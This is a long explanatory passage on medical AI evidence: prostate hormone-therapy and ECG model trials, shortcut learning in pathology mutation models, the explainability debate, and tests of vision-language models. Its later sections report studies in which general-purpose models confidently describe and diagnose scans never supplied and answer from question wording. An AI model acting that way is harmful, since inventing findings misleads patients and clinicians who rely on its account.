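The data do not fully support Spratt and colleagues' conclusion that most men at intermediate risk did not benefit from hormone therapy. For men with a negative test, the confidence interval runs from slightly more metastases with hormone therapy to 3.7 percentage points fewer, and a 3.7-point reduction is nearly the average benefit in the whole trial. The test also did not separate men by how much hormone therapy improved their overall survival, though this counts less against it because 78% of the deaths had causes other than prostate cancer.

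The validation is still a later analysis of one old trial. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes tests of this kind as promising but not fully ready for use, partly because archived trial slides may not reflect how hospitals prepare and scan tissue today. In August 2026, *First Patient Entrolled in DIRECT-AI Registry for Prostate Cancer Study*, in Imaging Technology News, reported that Artera had begun a national registry to study how useful its test is in practice. A registry can show whether the test changes doctors' decisions, but without random assignment it can't confirm who benefits from hormone therapy.

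### What the FDA authorised

In July 2025 the FDA (2025) authorised ArteraAI Prostate and created a new class of device for it, software that analyses images "for cancer prognosis". The authorised product estimates a man's ten-year risks of metastasis and of death from prostate cancer, but it doesn't predict the benefit of hormone therapy. It is also a different model from the one in the trial, since it uses only the slide image. The laboratory can enter clinical data, but the software only prints them in the report.

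In 2023, Artera advertised its test more broadly on its website, alongside *Clinical Validation of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Prognostic Model*, as helping to identify patients "who will benefit from treatment intensification". The evidence for this description comes from a different model and a different kind of study than the evidence for the narrower one.

The evidence for prognosis is a study of 886 patients at three US sites. Within ten years, 28.1% of the men in the high-risk category had metastases, compared with 3.3% in the low-risk category and 8.1% overall. The FDA's decision summary breaks these figures down by race:

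| Risk category | African American men | Other men |
|---|---|---|
| High | 35.6% | 27.4% |
| Low | 9.0% | 2.9% |
| All categories | 13.5% | 7.7% |

The categories rank patients correctly by risk in both groups, and the FDA considers them validated for both. But African American men in the low-risk category had an estimated metastasis rate of 9.0%, which was higher than that of the study's average patient. A doctor who told such a man that his risk was about 3% could be underestimating it by a factor of three. The study included only 72 African American men, so the 9.0% estimate is very uncertain.

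Nobody has published a list of the features the software relies on. For the hormone model, Spratt and colleagues report that tissue features accounted for more than 86% of the prediction. That figure includes both the Gleason score, a pathologist's grade of how abnormal the tumour looks, and the features the network extracted from the tiles. It shows that the slide mattered more than age or blood tests, but not which features of the slide mattered. UroToday's *Opening the black box* (2026) describes a 2026 conference presentation by Amol Shetty investigating whether Artera's score reflects meaningful tumour biology. Even a strong correlation between the score and some biological process would not show that the network relies on that process, because an aggressive tumour is abnormal in many ways at once.

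For this class of device, the FDA requires independent validation and results for relevant subgroups, but not an explanation of which features the model relies on. The question of whether a good trial makes such an explanation unnecessary also arises with electrocardiogram models.

### BRAF, microsatellites and tumour grade

Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues studied 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or womb cancer to test whether models that predict mutations from slides detect the mutations themselves. They published the study in Nature Biomedical Engineering as *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*.

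The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* gives the BRAF gene as an example. BRAF mutations often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), so a model can learn to detect MSI and report it as a BRAF mutation.

| | MSI | No MSI | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRAF mutation | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| No BRAF mutation | 80 | 820 | 900 |
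| All | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Take a model that recognises MSI perfectly and knows nothing about BRAF. It gives a high score to 70% of the patients with a BRAF mutation and a low score to 91% of those without one. With only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of these two rates:

AUC = (0.70 + 0.91) / 2 = 0.81

Suppose a model predicts BRAF mutations in 1,000 patients solely by detecting microsatellite instability (MSI). If 70 of the 150 patients with MSI have the mutation, as do 30 of the 850 without it, the model's AUC is about 0.81, which would look respectable in a paper. But within each group, every patient has the same score, so the AUC is 0.5. If doctors used the model to choose patients for a drug that targets BRAF, 80 of the 150 they selected would lack the mutation, and the 30 patients who have the mutation without MSI would not be selected.

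The researchers made this kind of comparison with real models, and accuracy often fell substantially within subgroups. *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?*, in The Pathologist, reports declines when they grouped patients by linked mutations, tumour grade or total number of mutations. Models that predict MSI in bowel cancer were among those affected.

For some predictions, the grade that a pathologist had already assigned was about 75% accurate, while the networks were just over 80% accurate. For those predictions, a hospital that bought such a network would gain about five percentage points of accuracy over using the grade alone.

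A network whose AUC falls within subgroups may still have learned something about the mutation. If the AUC dropped from 0.81 to 0.65, it would still be above the chance level of 0.5, so something other than the grouping variable would be helping. Comparing only tumours of the same grade can also be too strict. If the mutation itself raises the grade, this comparison removes a real sign of the mutation. Grade is still a poor sign for choosing a drug, because many other mutations raise it too.

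Grouping similar-looking tiles can sometimes reveal a misleading association. *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* used this method on a network that predicts whether a breast tumour has hormone receptors. Pathologists already knew of most of the associations. However, the network classified most tiles from mucinous tumours, which produce a lot of mucus, as lacking receptors, although most such tumours have them. The study suggests the training data may have contained too few of these tumours.

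### Laboratory signatures in shared collections

Kather and colleagues took most of their training slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection to which many American hospitals and other centres contributed. Owkin also trained MSIntuit on it. The contributing sites cut, stained and scanned their tissue differently, and they had different patients. Networks can identify which site a slide came from, much as X-ray networks can identify hospitals. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports, in a summary of this work, that they can still do so after software has evened out the stain colours.

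If MSI tumours were more common at some sites than others, using the site as a cue would improve a network's score in a test on randomly chosen patients from the same sites. Kather and colleagues' result in Germany suggests that their network did not depend heavily on such cues, because none of the German slides came from a site used in training.

*XDEEP-MSI* (2021) used tissue microarrays, in which one glass slide carries small spots of tissue from many patients. The model's internal values varied with the research project a sample came from, the slide it was on and the individual spot. Distributing the patients differently across new slides would have addressed the cause, but this required more tissue and was generally impractical. The developers instead trained the network to predict MSI while removing information about those three variables from its internal values. They report that very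 little dependence on the variables remained. Like attempts to remove race from chest X-ray networks, this method can only target cues that developers have already identified.

Regulators deal with part of this problem by limiting which equipment can be used. The FDA's evaluation of ArteraAI Prostate used slides scanned on one model of Philips scanner, and Artera must assess each additional scanner under a plan that the agency approved in advance.

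### Sex, age and race in 25 organs

In November 2026, Chen and colleagues published a survey of what else a slide reveals about a patient. They used 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. For each organ, they trained networks to predict the patient's sex, age group and self-reported race. They excluded organs such as the prostate and womb from the test for sex.

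| | Sex | Age group | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUC over all organs | 0.828 | 0.733 | 0.662 |
| Highest | 0.970 (stomach) | 0.882 (breast) | 0.793 (skin) |
| Lowest (pancreas) | 0.594 | 0.545 | 0.526 |
| Average fall when comparing patients with similar diagnoses | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.012 |

Mount Sinai stains and scans its slides centrally, so differences between laboratories are less likely to explain the AUCs than in The Cancer Genome Atlas. Different diagnoses don't explain much either, since the AUCs barely fell when the researchers compared patients with similar diagnoses, though those groups were broad. The amount of data may also matter, because the bowel, breast and stomach supplied three of the four largest sets of specimens and were among the organs with the highest AUCs. For age, the researchers divided the data by case instead of by patient, so slides from the same person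 could be in both the training and test data, which could make the result look better than it is.

Chen and colleagues did not identify the features responsible. They used a language model to search the medical literature for candidates, then checked its sources, also with a model's help. For race in skin slides, one candidate is pigment in the outer layer of the skin. Another is that doctors biopsy some conditions more often in some groups, so a network could detect these biopsy patterns. They tested neither explanation. As with chest X-rays, none of this shows that a cancer model uses race.

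### What better study design can fix

Developers of treatment tests have an advantage because slides from old randomised trials often survive. Artera could use them instead of recruiting men and waiting 15 years. Treatment in these trials was assigned at random, so it did not depend on the patient's prospects. A developer can reuse such a trial provided that the model is final before anyone tests it on that trial.

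Nobody can assign a mutation at random, so developers of mutation tests have to remove unwanted correlations by selecting patients. In the invented BRAF example, they could train on 30 patients from each of the four cells of the table. MSI would then be equally common with and without the mutation, and a model that recognised only MSI would have an AUC of 0.5. This would leave only 120 of the 1,000 patients. Balancing two levels of grade as well would make eight cells, and if the smallest held five patients, only 40 would remain. This loss of patients is a good reason for hospitals to pool their slides, even though pooling introduces the signatures of more laboratories. Developers can at least keep all the slides from each site in either the training or the test data, so that recognising a site does not help the model in the test.

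Testing whether a model relies on a shortcut takes fewer patients than training a model that doesn't. Minhas and colleagues recommend reporting results within subgroups, comparing models with simple baselines such as grade, and running permutation tests. In one version of a permutation test, the researcher shuffles the BRAF labels among patients with the same MSI status and recalculates the AUC. The model that recognises only MSI would still score 0.81, because the shuffling leaves all four numbers in the table unchanged. A model that detects BRAF itself would score lower on the shuffled labels, and the size of the drop would indicate how much it had learned beyond MSI.

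## Electrocardiogram models tested in clinical trials

Artera's researchers tested their hormone-therapy model on data from a trial that had ended years earlier, but developers of electrocardiogram models have run new trials in which doctors see a model's output for some patients and not for others. Such a trial can show whether a model helps patients even if nobody knows which features it relies on. These trials are still uncommon, and most of the 108 studies in *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction*, a review of work up to May 2026, only analyzed stored recordings.

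An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage through electrodes on the skin. In a normal beat, a small bump called the P wave appears as the electrical signal spreads through the two upper chambers, the atria. A tall spike follows as the signal reaches the lower chambers, the ventricles, and a broader wave appears as the ventricles recover. Doctors look at the shapes of these waves and measure the intervals between them. A standard recording lasts ten seconds and has 12 channels, called leads. Four of these are calculated from the others, so a network needs only eight. At 500 measurements a second, the network's input is 8 × 10 × 500 = 40,000 numbers.

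### Atrial fibrillation in a normal recording

In atrial fibrillation, the atria quiver instead of beating regularly, which raises the risk of stroke. The condition often comes and goes without symptoms, so a ten-second electrocardiogram can miss it. In *An artificial intelligence-enabled ECG algorithm for the identification of patients*, Attia, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019) trained a network to recognise people with atrial fibrillation from recordings made while their rhythm was normal.

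The researchers used 649,931 normal-rhythm recordings from 180,922 patients at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. A patient counted as positive if any other recording showed atrial fibrillation or flutter, a related rhythm. On one recording each from 36,280 patients not used in training, the AUC was 0.87. The network flagged 79.0% of the 3,051 patients with the condition and 20.5% of the others. Since most patients didn't have the condition, only about 26% of those flagged had it. When they used each patient's highest score from a month of recordings, the AUC rose to 0.90.

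Attia and colleagues suggest that the network may detect changes in the heart muscle that come before atrial fibrillation, such as scarring or enlarged chambers. They say it might also pick up tiny waves from small regions that are already fibrillating. In one study they cite, nearly a quarter of patients examined by ultrasound had fibrillation in a small pouch of the left atrium although their ECG looked normal. They call the lack of explainability a key limitation.

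The network may instead have been detecting the effects of drugs that control heart rhythm. More than half of the positive patients' test recordings were made within a week before or after their first recorded atrial fibrillation, and patients who have just had an episode may be taking such drugs. The same group had already trained networks to detect the levels of these drugs from an ECG. A network that recognised the drug would be detecting the doctor's diagnosis, like an X-ray network that recognises a chest tube. The AUC was higher (0.90) when the researchers tested only recordings made after the first episode. Suzuki, Motogi and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying patients with atrial fibrillation during sinus rhythm on ECG*, also report that their model did especially well when they included such recordings. Both results fit a drug effect, but they also fit changes that the episode itself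 left in the heart.

A later non-randomised trial, described in *How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine*, largely avoids this problem because its 1,003 participants had no diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. They wore a heart monitor for up to 30 days, which detected the condition in 48 of the 633 people the network had rated high risk (7.6%) and in 6 of the other 370 (1.6%). The network can therefore find people with unnoticed atrial fibrillation, though age could explain part of the difference, since the condition is more common in older people. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review from September 2026, concludes that prospective studies still have to determine whether monitoring guided by such models improves patients' outcomes.

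### Trials of models that detect a weak heartbeat

The ejection fraction is the share of the left ventricle's blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. A low ejection fraction (50% or less) often causes no symptoms at first, but doctors can treat the condition. They measure the ejection fraction with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs too much to give to everyone. A neural network that estimates it from an ECG could help them decide whom to scan.

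*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports the EAGLE trial, which randomised 120 primary care teams at 45 American clinics and hospitals. Half of the teams saw the neural network's results for adults who had a routine ECG. After a positive result, the doctor received an email suggesting an echocardiogram. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, the accompanying report briefly described the algorithm and included a phone number for questions.

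*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial of a different network in a Taiwanese hospital, among inpatients whose doctors were not heart specialists. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* summarises a third trial, which tested an ECG network and a digital stethoscope on Nigerian women during and after pregnancy.

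| Trial | Patients | New diagnoses with the model | New diagnoses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE, US primary care | 22,641 | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Taiwan, hospital inpatients | 13,631 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Nigeria, pregnancy and after | 1,232 | 4.1% | 2.0% |

EAGLE's extra diagnoses came from doctors ordering more echocardiograms for patients with a positive result. The network also ran in the control group without showing doctors its results, so the researchers could compare such patients in both groups. When doctors saw the result, 49.6% of these patients had an echocardiogram and 19.5% were diagnosed with low ejection fraction, compared with 38.1% and 14.5% when doctors didn't see it. Both groups had nearly four diagnoses for every ten patients scanned, so the extra scans led to a diagnosis about as often as the ones doctors would have ordered anyway. About half of the patients with a positive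 result had no scan even when doctors saw the result.

In the Taiwanese trial, doctors did not order more scans overall, but they consulted heart specialists about flagged patients more often (29.3% against 23.5%). Of the flagged patients who had a scan, 34.2% had a low ejection fraction, compared with 20.2% in the control group. Deaths within 30 days did not differ. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out that neither trial was designed to show whether earlier diagnosis keeps people out of hospital or helps them live longer.

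Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, pooled the three trials and found 36% more new diagnoses with the models, or one more for about every 204 people screened. They rate the certainty of this result as high in the text but low in a table. The low rating is easier to defend because doctors knew which patients had alerts. Also, all the women in the Nigerian intervention group had an echocardiogram at the start, as the protocol required, which by itself would find more cases.

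### A model that doctors rarely used

Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised 205 British general practices with about 1.5 million registered patients. Practices in the intervention group received a stethoscope that records heart sounds and a single-lead ECG for 15 seconds. Its algorithms check for a low ejection fraction, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. After a year, these practices had diagnosed no more heart failure than the others (rate ratio 0.94, confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

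The intervention practices had 701,933 patients but recorded only 12,725 examinations with the device, fewer than two per 100 patients. At that rate, even a very good model could hardly have changed the total. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker told Medcalf that the stethoscope added steps to consultations and was poorly integrated with electronic records. Patients examined with it had nearly twice as many new diagnoses of heart failure as patients who weren't. But doctors chose whom to examine and probably used the stethoscope when they already suspected heart disease, so this comparison is weak evidence about the algorithms.

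In a Mayo Clinic trial with 248 clinicians, an ECG model helped clinicians find about twice as many cases of advanced chronic liver disease as usual care did, according to ICT&health's *AI-ECG enables earlier detection of advanced liver disease*. Another model, EchoNext, detects six kinds of structural heart disease and now has FDA clearance. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance* reports that it identified 77% of such disease, compared with 64% for cardiologists who read the ECGs without it. Its developer, the cardiologist Pierre Elias, told Physics World that he has read more than 10,000 ECGs and cannot see in them what the model detects. A trial of EchoNext in eight emergency departments is due to end in 2026.

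### The Taiwanese mortality alert

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of a network that uses ECGs to predict death from any cause. The trial included 15,965 patients of 39 doctors in Taiwan. Doctors received a warning when a patient in the intervention group had a risk score above the 95th percentile. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group, or about one fewer death per 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the result was only just statistically significant.

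Nearly all of the difference was among patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69). In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, the cardiologist Eric Topol, who called the trial a milestone, puts the reduction at seven deaths per 100 such patients. Flagged patients also received more intensive care than comparable patients in the control group, but Lin and colleagues say they have not established exactly how the alert reduced mortality.

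In the high-risk group, deaths from heart disease fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. That is 2.2 fewer deaths per 100 patients, less than a third of the total reduction of seven. Most of the benefit was therefore in other causes of death, which suggests that the network finds people who are seriously ill in general. About 10% of the patients had high-risk ECGs, so if the two arms were the same size, deaths from heart disease fell from roughly 19 to two, and numbers this small can easily exaggerate an effect.

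The gap between the groups could also overstate the number of lives saved. Both groups shared the same doctors and presumably the same intensive care beds, so if beds were scarce, an alert that moved one patient into intensive care could have kept a control patient out. Randomising whole hospitals would avoid this but would require many more patients. Thirteen of the researchers may profit from use of the system outside Taiwan's military hospitals. The model's weights are not public, so other groups cannot test it independently.

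Taiwanese researchers also tested an alert for heart attacks in the ARISE trial. The typical time until doctors reopened the blocked artery was 82 minutes with the alert and 96 minutes without it. The trial randomised more than 43,000 patients, but *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* notes that this comparison includes only 145 of them.

### How far measured features explain the scores

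Other teams had tried to predict atrial fibrillation from named features, such as the interval between the P wave and the spike. According to Attia and colleagues, none of these features was good enough on its own to be useful in practice. They think the features probably interact in ways that conventional statistics miss. This is a guess, since they did not measure how close a combination of known features could come to the network's AUC of 0.87.

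Lin and colleagues compared their network's score with information doctors already had. The score correlated most strongly with age, heart rate and an early-warning score that hospitals calculate from vital signs. It mainly followed age among low-risk patients, and heart rate and the early-warning score among those at higher risk. The researchers also trained decision-tree models to predict the network's output from patient characteristics, measured ECG features, or both.

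If such a model predicts the score well, most of the information in the score is available elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that measured features predict death with an AUC of 0.75 and the network has an AUC of 0.85. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so the measurements achieve 0.25 of the network's 0.35 advantage over guessing, or about 70%. The network might still rely on different features, as the models that used the border and the pen mark did.

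Lengthening one interval in a recording by a few hundredths of a second and running the network on the altered recording would test more directly whether the network relies on that interval. A researcher would have to make the interval the same in every patient's recording and recalculate the AUC to measure how much it contributes to overall accuracy.

The correlations affect how to interpret the mortality trial, even if the network's features remain unknown. If the score is largely a summary of age, heart rate and vital signs, an alert based on those three might have saved as many patients. The trial compared the network with usual care, so it didn't test this possibility.

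### London's comparison with aspirin

The review *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* says it is very important to find reasonable explanations for such models' predictions. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes this kind of demand in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it works, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood, but they use both drugs because they have been shown to help. London adds that plausible theories about how a treatment works have often turned out to be wrong, so a plausible explanation is a poor substitute for evidence of benefit.

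In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam similarly recommend rigorous validation instead of explanations of single predictions. They call it a false hope that a doctor can judge from such an explanation whether to trust the prediction. A doctor who sees part of an ECG highlighted is likely to fill in a medically sensible reason for it, whether or not the model used that reason.

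EAGLE supports this position. Doctors in the trial knew almost nothing about how the network worked, yet the extra scans they ordered were productive. The British stethoscope trial supports it indirectly, because the reported obstacles were extra work and poor software, which explaining the model would not have removed.

The argument is stronger for a low ejection fraction than for the mortality alert. An echocardiogram can check the first prediction within days, so a false alarm leads to one unnecessary scan. No test can check a prediction that a patient will die, and the doctor has to act before the outcome is known. Confidence in that alert therefore depends almost entirely on one trial whose result was barely significant. Showing that a model improves on usual care also doesn't show that it has to be opaque. A readable model of the kind Rudin recommends might have done as well, but none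 of these trials included one.

### When the recordings change

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a network's predictions can change even when its weights don't. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule everywhere, but a network's predictions also depend on the recording machine, where staff place the electrodes and which patients they record. All of Attia and colleagues' recordings came from one make of machine. If their network relies on tiny waves near the P wave, a new machine that filters out more noise could erase those waves while leaving a recording that looks fine to a doctor. A trial completed before the switch to the new machine would not reveal the problem.

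Hospitals can monitor a model after they start using it, but how well this works depends on what they can observe. For example, a hospital might record electrocardiograms from 10,000 patients a year, 200 of whom have an undiagnosed low ejection fraction. In earlier tests, Tsai and colleagues' network detected 72.4% of such cases and correctly cleared 89.1% of other patients. A new machine might lower the detection rate to 50% and change nothing else.

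| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 1,213 | 1,168 |
| Flagged patients with a low ejection fraction | 145 (12%) | 100 (9%) |
| Cases missed | 55 | 100 |

The number of missed cases almost doubles, but the number of alerts falls by less than 4%, too little to notice. The share of alerts that are correct falls more clearly, but the hospital can detect this only if it scans the flagged patients, and in EAGLE half of them had no scan. Looking for missed cases directly is even harder. If the hospital scanned 500 randomly chosen patients the network had cleared, it would expect to find about three cases with the old machine and six with the new one, too few to tell the two machines apart.

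When a hospital changes machines, a cheaper check is to record a few hundred patients on both and compare the scores. But someone has to think of doing this, and when patients or staff change gradually, no particular date prompts a check. If the hospital knew which features the network relies on, it would know which changes to look out for. That requires knowledge of the model as a whole, which is different from the explanations of single predictions that Ghassemi and colleagues criticise.

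Monitoring the mortality alert is harder because the alert changes the outcome it predicts. If it prevents seven deaths per 100 flagged patients, a score that was accurate before will seem to overestimate their risk by seven percentage points. A hospital could mistake this success for drift. If the network's developers then retrained it on the new data, it would learn that dangerous ECGs are safer than they are, just as the pneumonia model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Withholding the alert for a small random group of patients would keep the data usable, but doctors who believe the trial's result would find that hard to justify.

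## General-purpose models that read scans and explain themselves in words

Each of the electrocardiogram models answers one question that its developers chose in advance. A general-purpose model such as GPT-5 or Gemini takes a scan and any question about it, and answers in ordinary language. A doctor can also ask for its reasons, but these don't reliably show which features the prediction relies on. In tests, they often leave out something that determined the answer, and sometimes they describe a scan that the model never received.

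### How an image and a question become an answer

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. Typically, a program cuts the image into small squares, and one part of the network turns each square into a list of numbers. The network also turns the words of the question, or pieces of them, into lists of the same length. The network's layers combine all these lists, and the last layer gives every word piece in the vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next. The program picks one with a high score, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete.

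A network trained for one diagnosis has a fixed output, such as the probability of pneumonia, and its developers trained it on X-rays labelled for that purpose. The nearest equivalent in a vision-language model is the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" after a question about pneumonia. Developers train this kind of model largely to predict the next piece of text, using huge collections of writing and of images with captions or reports, and then adjust it to give useful answers. They don't choose its features or the medical task, and they need not have anticipated the question about pneumonia.

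This training favours anything that helps predict the next word, and the wording of a question often helps a lot. For a yes-or-no question, a rough picture is:

score for "yes" − score for "no" = a (from the words) + b (from the image)

The model answers "yes" if the sum of a and b is above zero. In a real network the two parts interact, so nobody can simply read them off. But the sum shows how a model can give the right answer about a scan even when the scan contributed nothing to that answer.

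### Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors

On October 22, 2026, Science published a study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft AI presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The scores below are from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% (22% without reference works) |
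| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Earlier tests usually gave a model all the findings at once, often with multiple-choice answers. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King of Microsoft said in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO has to request findings. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version that starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A second model holds the case file and reveals only what the system requests. If the file lacks a result, the second model generates a plausible one, so that a missing result doesn't reveal that the test was irrelevant.

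In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors. One ranks the most likely diagnoses, another picks tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches costs, and a fifth checks for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, identified antibiotic poisoning as the likely cause, ordered $3,431 of care including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO, running on the same kind of model, first asked about hand sanitizer and then confirmed the correct diagnosis for $795.

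Memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, because the 2025 version did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. But all the patients in the hard cases were ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. The physicians also had no specialist colleagues to consult. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

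MAI-DxO's scores are strong evidence that models can reason well from medical findings, but the 2025 version received those findings as text. When it ordered a CT scan, it got a description in words, and Nori and colleagues list images as future work. In another 2026 study, an OpenAI model made a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). That model also worked from text alone, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). In both studies, people had already turned what they saw into named features, so neither study tested whether a model can do that step itself.

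### Answers about scans that nobody supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models about images without attaching any. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that researchers commonly add in such tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of non-existent image, 200 times each: a chest X-ray, brain scan, electrocardiogram, pathology slide and skin photograph. It named a disease more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis, and its common answers included heart attack and melanoma. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore be diagnosed with melanoma with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

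The researchers then tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six standard sets of image questions, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. This ratio somewhat overstates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. For example, a model that gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right with the images and 60% without them has kept 75% of its accuracy, but only a third of its advantage over the 50% it would get by guessing.

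Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model that cannot process images, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights, on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same test, it beat all the leading vision-language models they compared, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck can't explain this result, so the questions and answer options must contain patterns that reveal many of the answers, much as the hospital an X-ray came from helped predict pneumonia in the X-ray collections.

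To find questions that a model can answer without seeing the image, test designers often tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse under that instruction than when the researchers let it proceed as if an image were there, so this check misses some of these questions.

A model that can answer without a scan might still use the scan when it has one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested this by asking 2,548 yes-or-no questions and then replacing each X-ray with one for which the right answer was the opposite. One model answered "yes" whichever X-ray it was given. Another changed its answers, but the changes did not track the correct answers. Four systems used the image, but after the swap they kept about half of their originally correct answers, which were now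 wrong.

A medical model given only the text of the questions scored 55.3%, not far above guessing, and two of the systems with access to the X-rays scored lower than this text-only model. On questions that require the image, the best system beat the text-only model by 10.4 percentage points, so it was using some information from the X-rays.

GPT-5.6, the newest model in these studies, did better. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and Lasik, 2026) tested models on image questions from Polish specialist exams for doctors and dentists. GPT-5.6 answered 79.0% correctly and was the only model to beat the approximate human score. As a group, though, the models got more useful information from the question than from the image, and they beat chance when shown only the answer options.

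The 2026 paper *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* proposes a training remedy that pairs each image with a similar-looking one that has a different correct answer, and penalises the model if its prediction stays the same. This targets the part of the prediction that comes from the image, whereas more training on ordinary questions could strengthen either that part or the rest.

### Two kidneys where the scan shows one

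About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined at the bottom. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) collected 100 images of such rare anatomy and 100 matching images of typical anatomy. They asked 25 models, most of them from 2025, simple questions about the images, such as how many fingers a hand has.

| | Usual anatomy | Rare anatomy |
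|---|---|---|
| Three medical students, average | 91.2% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% |
| All 25 models, average | 71% | 28% |

When the models made errors, they mostly gave the normal count. They answered "five" in 74% of cases when shown a hand with extra fingers, and "two" in 96% of cases when shown fused kidneys.

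Expecting two kidneys is reasonable when the evidence from the scan is weak. Before anyone looks at the scan, the odds are 499 to 1 in favour of two separate kidneys. Suppose a model extracts only weak evidence from the image, which raises the odds of a fused kidney 100-fold. The odds are still about 5 to 1 in favour of two kidneys, so "two" is the better answer. The students could see the fused kidney clearly, so for them the image outweighed the expectation. A model that always answers "two" is wrong for only one patient in 500, so training on ordinary patients hardly corrects this shortcut, even though it fails for the patients whose scans matter most.

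Mayer and colleagues tried several fixes. In one family of models, increasing the size from 2 billion to 235 billion weights raised accuracy on rare anatomy from 25.0% to 25.9%. Having GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason more before answering changed their accuracy on rare anatomy by at most 4 points. Mentioning in the question that the anatomy might be unusual raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for most of the models they tried, but lowered it for one. When models could answer "unsure", they did so for only 2.5% of the images showing rare anatomy.

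Mayer and colleagues tested only general-purpose models and a few medical versions of them. They note that their results do not show whether conventional networks built to find or outline one organ have the same weakness.

### The same question in other words

If a model's answer depends partly on how a question is worded, rewording the question may change the answer. For example, a model might deny that a patient has a pneumothorax but agree, when asked about the same image, that the patient has a collapsed lung, although these are two names for one condition. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, measured how often this happens. They used a language model to reword 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Another language model kept only the versions that should have the same answer as the original for every X-ray, which left 92,856 rewordings.

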